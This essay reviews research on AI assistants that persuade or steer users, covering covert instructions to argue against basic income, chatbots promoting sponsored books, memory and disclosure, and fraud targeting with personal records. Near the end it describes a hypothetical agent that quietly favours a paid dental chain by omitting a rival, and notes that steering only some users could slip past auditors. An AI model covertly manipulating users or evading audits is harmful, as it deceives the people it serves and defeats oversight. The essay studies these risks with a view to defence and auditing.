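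Participants first used the assistant for four weeks. The researchers asked those who already had an AI assistant to have it write down their instructions and preferences for the new one, so the new assistant knew something about many of its users from the start. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group kept the ordinary assistant. The second group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

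Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the confidence interval just touched zero, so the effect could be chance. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to a shift of 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

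Covert persuasion failed mostly because the assistant rarely had a chance to attempt it. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never seen an argument about it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everybody's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to jobs and money, which come up fairly often. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

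The arguments were also weak when they appeared. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Among people who received at least one such argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

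Users with the covert assistant were more likely to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and were less willing to go on using it or recommend it. They didn't trust it less or use it less during the study, so any harm to a company might take time to appear.

The experiment compared two sets of instructions for the same assistant, so it didn't test whether an assistant with personal data is more persuasive than one without. It shows that some knowledge of the user, four weeks of familiarity and daily access gave the assistant little influence. A company could try harder than Velez and colleagues, who deliberately restrained their instructions and didn't train the model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content. On the other hand, views on basic income should be easier to move than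 views on abortion. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

### A chatbot that sells books

A shopping assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence the user, because the user has already asked for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive from a catalog of 5,495 titles. Most didn't know that the software had randomly assigned sponsored status to a fifth of the books they saw. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

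The last column of the table measures how well people noticed the promotion. It is the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across everyone, with people who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How the software treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
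| Chatbot listed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference, but telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books more than doubled the rate at which people chose them. The warning and the label lowered that rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. All five models were about equally effective at promoting the books, so switching among these brands wouldn't have avoided the effect.

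The chatbot had no stored data about the shopper, only what the shopper typed during the session. Participants had answered a survey about their reading habits, but the chatbot's instructions, which Salvi and colleagues print in full, contain no profile. When it argued openly, the chatbot tied sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than it did other books.

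Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to its descriptions of the others, or described them flatly, than when it linked a book to their tastes. Caveats were associated with a 20.9-point increase in choosing a sponsored book, flat descriptions with 18.9 points and links to the shopper's tastes with 11.8. These figures are only associations, because the models chose their own techniques in each conversation, but the two strongest techniques require no knowledge of the customer. A rule limiting what the shop could store would have left almost all of this influence in place.

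When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade. The stakes were low, and people may resist more when they are spending hundreds of dollars of their own. On the other hand, the software picked the sponsored books at random, and Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser who matched offers to customers could do better. Personal data would help with that, but customers also want recommendations that suit them. Whether the assistant is serving or steering the customer then depends on whether it would have recommended the same book without being paid.

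### What memory does to the user

A long memory could also influence people gradually, by leading them to feel close to the assistant, tell it more and depend on it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined this with 992 people who talked with an assistant about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the assistant remembered nothing. For another, it received a growing summary of the earlier conversations. For the third, it had a profile from the first day, which Gemini had written from the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life, personality and interests.

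| Outcome | Growing memory, compared with none | Profile, compared with none | In the original plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the assistant | No significant difference | No significant difference | Yes |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | No significant difference | No significant difference | Yes |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | 0.48 more suggestions | No significant difference | No |
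| Disclosure, as users reported it | No significant difference | No significant difference | Yes |
| Disclosure, as counted in the messages | Rose faster from day to day | No significant difference in the average | No |

People in all three groups felt closer to the assistant each day and said their conversations were getting deeper, even when it had forgotten everything overnight. Repeated use seems to have mattered more than memory. To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people to suggest unusual uses for a household object and counted how many impossible ideas they accepted from the AI. A bonus supposedly depended partly on the suggestions being plausible. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible ideas.

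The two differences in the table are weaker evidence than the rest, because Akbulut and colleagues did not plan those tests in advance or correct for the number of tests they ran. The differences could therefore be due to chance, but they matter most for a personal agent. The researchers counted 3.34 pieces of personal information per conversation with the remembering assistant and 3.04 with the forgetful one, a difference of about 10% that narrowly missed statistical significance. Users didn't report telling the remembering assistant more, so they may not have noticed. If the effect is real, an assistant's memory leads users to disclose more, and its record of them will grow larger than they intended.

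After the first conversation, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the assistant's advice. Memory can't explain this in the group whose assistant had a growing memory, because that assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions about how to personalize answers probably put people off. The gap narrowed over the following days, most clearly for the group with profiles.

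By the end, people in all the groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Their comfort in asking people had fallen in the group without memory and in the group with growing memory, but not in the group with profiles. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an assistant feels more like a person when it recalls yesterday's conversation than when it recites facts from a questionnaire. In an earlier experiment that they describe, access to past chats had no effect on users' emotional and social health but made them see the AI more as a friend than as a tool.

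The study lasted only five days, the subjects were fixed in advance, and the assistant had no aim of its own. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. It found that memory makes people at most a little more open to influence, but it did not measure what a company could do with that openness after a year.

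### Choosing whom to approach, and when

In the political and donation experiments, the persuader already had the person's attention, and the data could help only with the wording. In ordinary life, a persuader first has to decide whom to approach, when, and with what offer, and a detailed record may help much more with those decisions.

Suppose a telephone fraud works on one person in a hundred, and the fraudster can make 1,000 calls before the bank notices. Calling people at random produces 10 victims. If a stolen record shows who has savings and was recently widowed, and the fraud works on one in ten of them, 1,000 calls to them produce 100. Calling at random with a script that was 5% more persuasive, roughly the gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured from personal data, would produce 10.5.

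The advantage of knowing whom to target shrinks when a fraudster has an AI that can call a million people a day, because there is less reason to choose among them. But every attempt on the wrong person risks a complaint, and the users in the basic income experiment noticed even a restrained campaign. A fraudster who approaches only the most promising targets attracts less attention.

Matching messages to individuals can matter on some issues and not on others. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which both randomly chosen and carefully selected messages changed opinions on basic income, but only messages matched to the individual clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy.

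Velez and colleagues tested the effect of timing in an analysis they ran after seeing their results. Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one within a week, and 0.034 among everybody. If the effect fades within days, the best time to argue is just before the person votes or buys, and an assistant that reads the person's calendar and mail can tell when that is. The researchers warn against reading the figures as cause and effect, because people who talked about money that week may differ from the others.

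Shen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict how far 1,035 people would change their beliefs after a conversation with an AI. Without a profile, the predictions of four models correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Adding age, work, personality scores and moral values raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 but barely changed the other three. However, the models had already read the conversation and knew the person's starting belief, so the test doesn't show whether a profile would help a fraudster choose a target before any conversation takes place.

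Fraud, blackmail and discrimination can exploit personal records with little need for persuasive skill. A caller who knows the name of a patient's dental clinic and the date of their crown can pass for the clinic. A blackmailer needs a secret and the addresses of the people who mustn't learn it, and writing skill can't make up for not having them. A landlord who learns of an applicant's illness can quietly pick someone else without persuading anybody. In these cases the harm comes from the information itself, so keeping it from the person who would misuse it prevents the harm or at least makes it much harder to cause.

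The persuasion experiments don't measure any of these three. Lermen and colleagues identified people behind pseudonyms, which is a step toward blackmail, and the CIMemories test included disclosures to a simulated landlord, which are a step toward discrimination. Neither test measured what a blackmailer or a real landlord would have done next.

A record could also help a company hide its own steering. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could detect it by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the replies. That works if the assistant treats everybody alike. But an assistant that steered only users whose memory mentioned an inheritance would give an answer without the steering to an auditor with a new account. To detect this, the auditor would have to invent many users with believable memories and compare how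 the assistant treated them.

### Steering by an agent whose data stays private

On-device inference, encrypted memory and secure enclaves all limit who outside the agent can read the record. The agent itself still has to read it to do its job, so whoever sets the agent's goals can use the record without seeing it.

The agent asked to move the dentist appointment could use a model that runs entirely on the user's phone and still steer the user. In this example, the company that makes the agent signs a contract with a chain of dental clinics and sends out an update telling the agent to favor the chain where possible. The agent has access to details of the temporary crown, the school run and the user's dislike of early mornings. It tells the user that the usual clinic has nothing suitable for two weeks, which is true, and that a branch of the chain can finish the crown on Thursday at eleven.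 It doesn't mention that an independent dentist next door also has a free slot. Only the booking has left the phone, and the company has learned nothing about the user's dental treatment. Selecting advertisements based on conversations works similarly, except that the company's servers process the conversations.

Two experiments show how much a chatbot's aim matters. In one, instructions to promote sponsored books raised their share from 26.8% to 61.2%, with the same kind of chatbot and the same catalog. In the other, Shen and colleagues tested hidden aims in conversations about everyday problems, such as loneliness, investing or whether companies can be trusted with data. Each participant chose a question, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again. Some versions of GPT-4o had a harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it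 or encouraging risky investments. Others had a benevolent aim or none. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of shifting toward the harmful belief.

In some of these conversations GPT-4o also had the person's profile and was told to use it without mentioning it. An agent on a phone would be in much the same position, but with a far richer profile. Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment on financial and emotional decisions in which a hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as a hidden aim combined with explicit psychological tactics. Someone could therefore misuse an agent without knowing any psychology.

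Software that looks for manipulative language may miss manipulation. Shen and colleagues used tools from earlier research to score all their conversations, and only one of nine measures correlated significantly, though weakly (0.14), with how far people's beliefs moved. An agent can steer people by leaving things out, as it did with the dentist next door, and then there is no manipulative sentence to detect.

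Models for phones and laptops are less capable than those in the cloud, but that may not protect users much. Hackenburg and colleagues made a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9. The small model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and a version of GPT-4o chose the most persuasive, so the combination could not have run on a laptop. Training the small model on successful conversations, which would have let it run on a laptop alone, made no significant difference. Dalmiere and colleagues did get a gain from training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments, but they compared it with a version trained on conspiracy websites, which is a weak baseline.

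If conversations stay on the device, the company can't learn directly from them what persuades its users. Hackenburg and colleagues needed 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions before and after, to train the model that chose the replies. A company could pay volunteers for such data, as the researchers did, or use privacy techniques to learn from its users without seeing their conversations. Private training of the kind Google uses for its keyboard could teach a small model which offers people accept, and that might be enough to choose among sales pitches written by a larger model. Differential privacy would hide what any one person bought, but the agent would still learn how to sell to people in general.

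Labels don't seem to be enough either, since more than half of the warned shoppers still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part of a system that recommends from the part that promotes, limiting the techniques an agent may use, and letting outsiders audit its instructions. People who run an open-source agent at home can read its instructions and delete any they don't like, but they would have to test the model to find a preference built in by training.

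Local software makes that testing easier. Researchers can install the same version everybody else has, fill its memory with invented personal histories and ask it for a dentist a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. They can repeat the test after every update. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, they can't be sure they are testing the version other people get.
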